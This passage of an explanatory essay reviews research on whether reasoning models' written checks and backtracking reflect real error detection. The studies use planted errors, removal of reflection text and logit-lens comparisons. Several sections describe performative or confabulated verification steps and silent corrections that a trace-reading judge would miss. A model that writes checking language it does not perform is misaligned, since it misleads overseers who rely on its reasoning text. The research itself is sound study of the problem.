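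The most useful check does not use the labels. The researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the right methods and notice missing information, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. When they prompted it to express doubt at every step, accuracy fell to 80.2%. Results were similar on a second set of mathematics questions, while neither change was statistically significant on graduate-level science. Prompts based on the ranking can therefore affect accuracy. But the first prompt changed several behaviors at once, and the second required doubt even when the model was fairly confident, so neither isolates the effect of calibration.

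Together, the checks don't resolve the objection. A direct test would be to relabel a sample of the traces without showing the judge the correct answer, then recalculate the Lift. Without that test, the very high figures for confidence calibration and knowledge alignment are hard to interpret. The objection applies less to the figures for self-correction, although a judge that is shown the correct answer might still be less likely to label a revision as a correction when the final answer is wrong.

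### Planting an error

Lift compares whole traces, so it can't show whether the model checks anything in a particular passage. A more direct approach is to plant an error in a trace and see whether the model reacts. A reaction means little without a comparison to correct steps, because a model that writes "wait" after every step would also write it after every error.

Kou and colleagues therefore made two versions of the start of each solution, one with correct steps only and one with a single arithmetic error. They had the model continue both, and recorded whether a revision marker such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of continuations with a marker after an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share with a marker after correct steps. Two measures from signal detection theory combine them:

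d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the marker is equally likely after errors and correct steps, and a higher d′ means the marker separates the two better. The criterion, c, falls as the model becomes more likely to write the marker after either kind of step. The table gives the results for "wait" in OLMo-3 7B before and after zero-RL training.

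| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

After RL, z(0.737) is 0.63 and z(0.254) is −0.66, so d′ is 1.29. RL made "wait" more common after correct steps, but increased it much more after errors. When Kou and colleagues counted every revision marker, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09. They had instead predicted that "wait" would lose its connection to errors as it became more frequent.

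RL doesn't always make revision markers more informative. In the version of OLMo-3 7B that went through SFT before RL, d′ for all revision markers rose only from 0.82 to 1.02, and in the 32-billion-parameter version it fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.86.

This is good evidence that the model often writes "wait" in response to something in the preceding text. Most uses of the word may still not follow a mistake, because correct steps usually far outnumber errors. If 5% of steps contained an error and the rates in the table applied, only about 13% of the uses of "wait" after RL would follow one. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a bad assumption or an unsuitable method. It records whether the model writes a marker, not whether it finds and fixes the error.

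A model can also fix an error without writing anything that a judge could label. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of four models and compared each trace's conclusion with the model's final answer. In one case, the planted error 3 + 4 = 6 led to a conclusion of $20 in the trace, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

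Three models distilled from R1 most often gave the right final answer after a trace with the wrong conclusion. On grade-school word problems, they did this 55% to 78% of the time and corrected the error within the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the trace in 42.7% of cases and only in the final answer in another 20.1%. A judge that counted self-corrections in the traces would find a large difference between Qwen3-4B and the R1-distilled models, but would miss most of the distilled models' recoveries.

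Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorized the answers or ignored the faulty trace. The pattern persisted on new problems that weren't public, and when the researchers hid the question so the model had to rely on its trace. But a final answer can include worked steps, so a model might fix the error by redoing the calculation there. At most 1.9% of traces without planted errors had a wrong conclusion followed by a correct answer. The models therefore seem much better at recovering from planted errors than from their own, which may be harder to spot.

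### Removing the text after the first answer

If a passage of checking affects the answer, removing it should sometimes change the result. Kang and colleagues studied the text that models write after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They used a language model to find every point where a response gave a possible answer, and people who checked a sample of these points judged that the model had identified 94% of them correctly. The researchers called the text between one answer and the next a reflection, and recorded whether the answer changed.

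More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

They then stopped the models early, once a few plausible answers had appeared, which saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.9%. Most of the removed text was therefore unnecessary. The loss is small compared with the model's total accuracy but fairly large compared with the few points that reflection adds.

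A reflection that confirms an answer can still be a real check, since a good check should leave a correct answer alone. The share of wrong first answers that the model fixes is more informative. Suppose that 70% of first answers are right and reflection raises accuracy to 73%. The model has then fixed about one in ten of its wrong answers, or slightly more if it also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. That is a weak check, but better than the 2% suggests.

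The study also leaves out checks that come before the first answer. In the traces that Lee and colleagues turned into graphs, checks of intermediate steps were about three times as common as checks of a final answer, so some of the most useful verification may happen before the text that Kang and colleagues examined.

They also found that reflections can be useful as training data without being useful as checks. They fine-tuned two models on sets of correct traces cut after one to six answers, with 28 million tokens in every set. On average, the models trained on traces with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. About 3.75 points of that gain came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 from what the models wrote afterward.

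Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with more reflections shows the model more ways to solve the same problem. This could be another reason priming works. Examples full of checking and backtracking might prepare a model for RL by improving its first attempt, even if the model's own checks rarely find a mistake.

### Comparing the text with activations

A model's activations may show whether a written check coincides with a change in the answer the model is heading toward. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined this in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step of a trace, they measured the probability of the correct answer using the logit lens, which converts activations into next-token probabilities. They treated the model as committed to that answer if its probability was above 30%, and compared this with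 whether the text had stated the answer yet.

The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% were what the researchers call "confabulated steps", which barely changed the probability of the answer. In one example, a distilled version of R1 had to trace a path through a set of connections. The probability of the correct answer was above 80% from the first step, but the model wrote over 30 more steps, including "Let me verify by tracing the path". A judge would probably label this sentence as verification.

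The researchers also used three language models to sort 300 examples into five kinds of mismatch. Agreement among the judges was good, with an AC1 of 0.78, but their majority label matched the activation-based label in only 24% of cases. They mostly chose "premature convergence", meaning the model settled on its answer early. Li, Yang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that these steps look like ordinary reasoning to anyone who can't see the activations.

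The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Each judge gave one label to a whole example, while the activation-based method labeled separate steps, and a model that settles early will usually produce many steps with little change. The categories also overlap, so a judge and a probe could choose different labels for the same event. According to the paper's appendix, the judges also saw summary signals from the activation analysis, so they weren't working from the text alone. The 24% does show that judges can agree with each other but agree poorly with another kind of evidence. It doesn't measure how often a verification label is wrong, since verification wasn't one of the five categories.

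The paper's argument that these steps are empty has a related problem. In 314 examples, the model's committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, and the researchers argue that real verification would have produced at least a few revisions. But they defined confabulated steps as ones in which the probability of the answer hardly moved, so a check that led to a revision would have fallen into another category. We would also expect a flat probability when a check confirms the answer.

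Their replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the text. Replacing confabulated steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing neighboring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. The original wording of the confabulated steps was therefore mostly unnecessary for reaching the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the same kind of step would catch an error if there were one.

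The logit lens is also a limited measure of what a model has worked out. In one solution, the model had already derived that a sum must be at least 16, but the probability of the answer was still zero. It jumped to 100% only at the next step, when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The method may sometimes detect that the model is about to write the answer, well after the reasoning has established it.

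Altering the activations gives firmer evidence than reading them. Phan and colleagues averaged a model's activations over cases where it silently recovered from a planted error, then subtracted its average activations over ordinary correct solutions. Adding this difference to a model's activations while it worked made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting the difference made it worse. Some of what a model does to detect errors therefore seems to be measurable, even when its text shows no sign of checking.

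### What would count as genuine search

A passage labeled as verification or backtracking can reasonably be counted as part of a genuine search if the model considers at least two alternatives, applies a test that can distinguish good ones from bad ones, and changes what it does next based on the result. These conditions concern the passage's role in the solution, so they don't depend on whether the model experiences anything like human doubt.

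The invented Countdown trace with a target of 84 seems to meet all three conditions, since the model rejects 75 and stops once it reaches 84. But one trace can't establish the third condition, because we don't know what the model would have done if its first result had been 84.

Researchers can test whether a check is real by editing the trace. They could stop it just after a calculation, change the puzzle's numbers so that the result does or doesn't match the target, and sample many continuations of each version. If the model accepts the result 95% of the time when it matches and 3% of the time when it doesn't, the comparison is clearly guiding the search. If the model writes "that works" 90% of the time in both versions, it is using the language of verification without really checking. A check that finds a match can pass this experiment as easily as one that finds a mismatch, because the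 experiment measures how the model would have responded to a different result.

The conditions also help sort some of the earlier examples. In the trace from the model that Cai and colleagues primed on mismatched examples, the apparent test had no visible effect on the answer. Their model that kept restarting from the original numbers did reject results that missed the target, so its search was real but inefficient. A list of attempts with no commentary can also meet the conditions without containing any labeled behavior, if the model stops because it has reached the target.

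In a proof or an open-ended question, it is harder to identify the alternatives or to change the result of a check without changing the rest of the problem. Planting an error in a passage and comparing the continuations with those from a clean copy is probably the most practical substitute. Doing this for every labeled passage would take a lot of work, but a few dozen passages from before and after RL, with several continuations of each, could show whether the model's checks had become better at catching errors or only more frequent.
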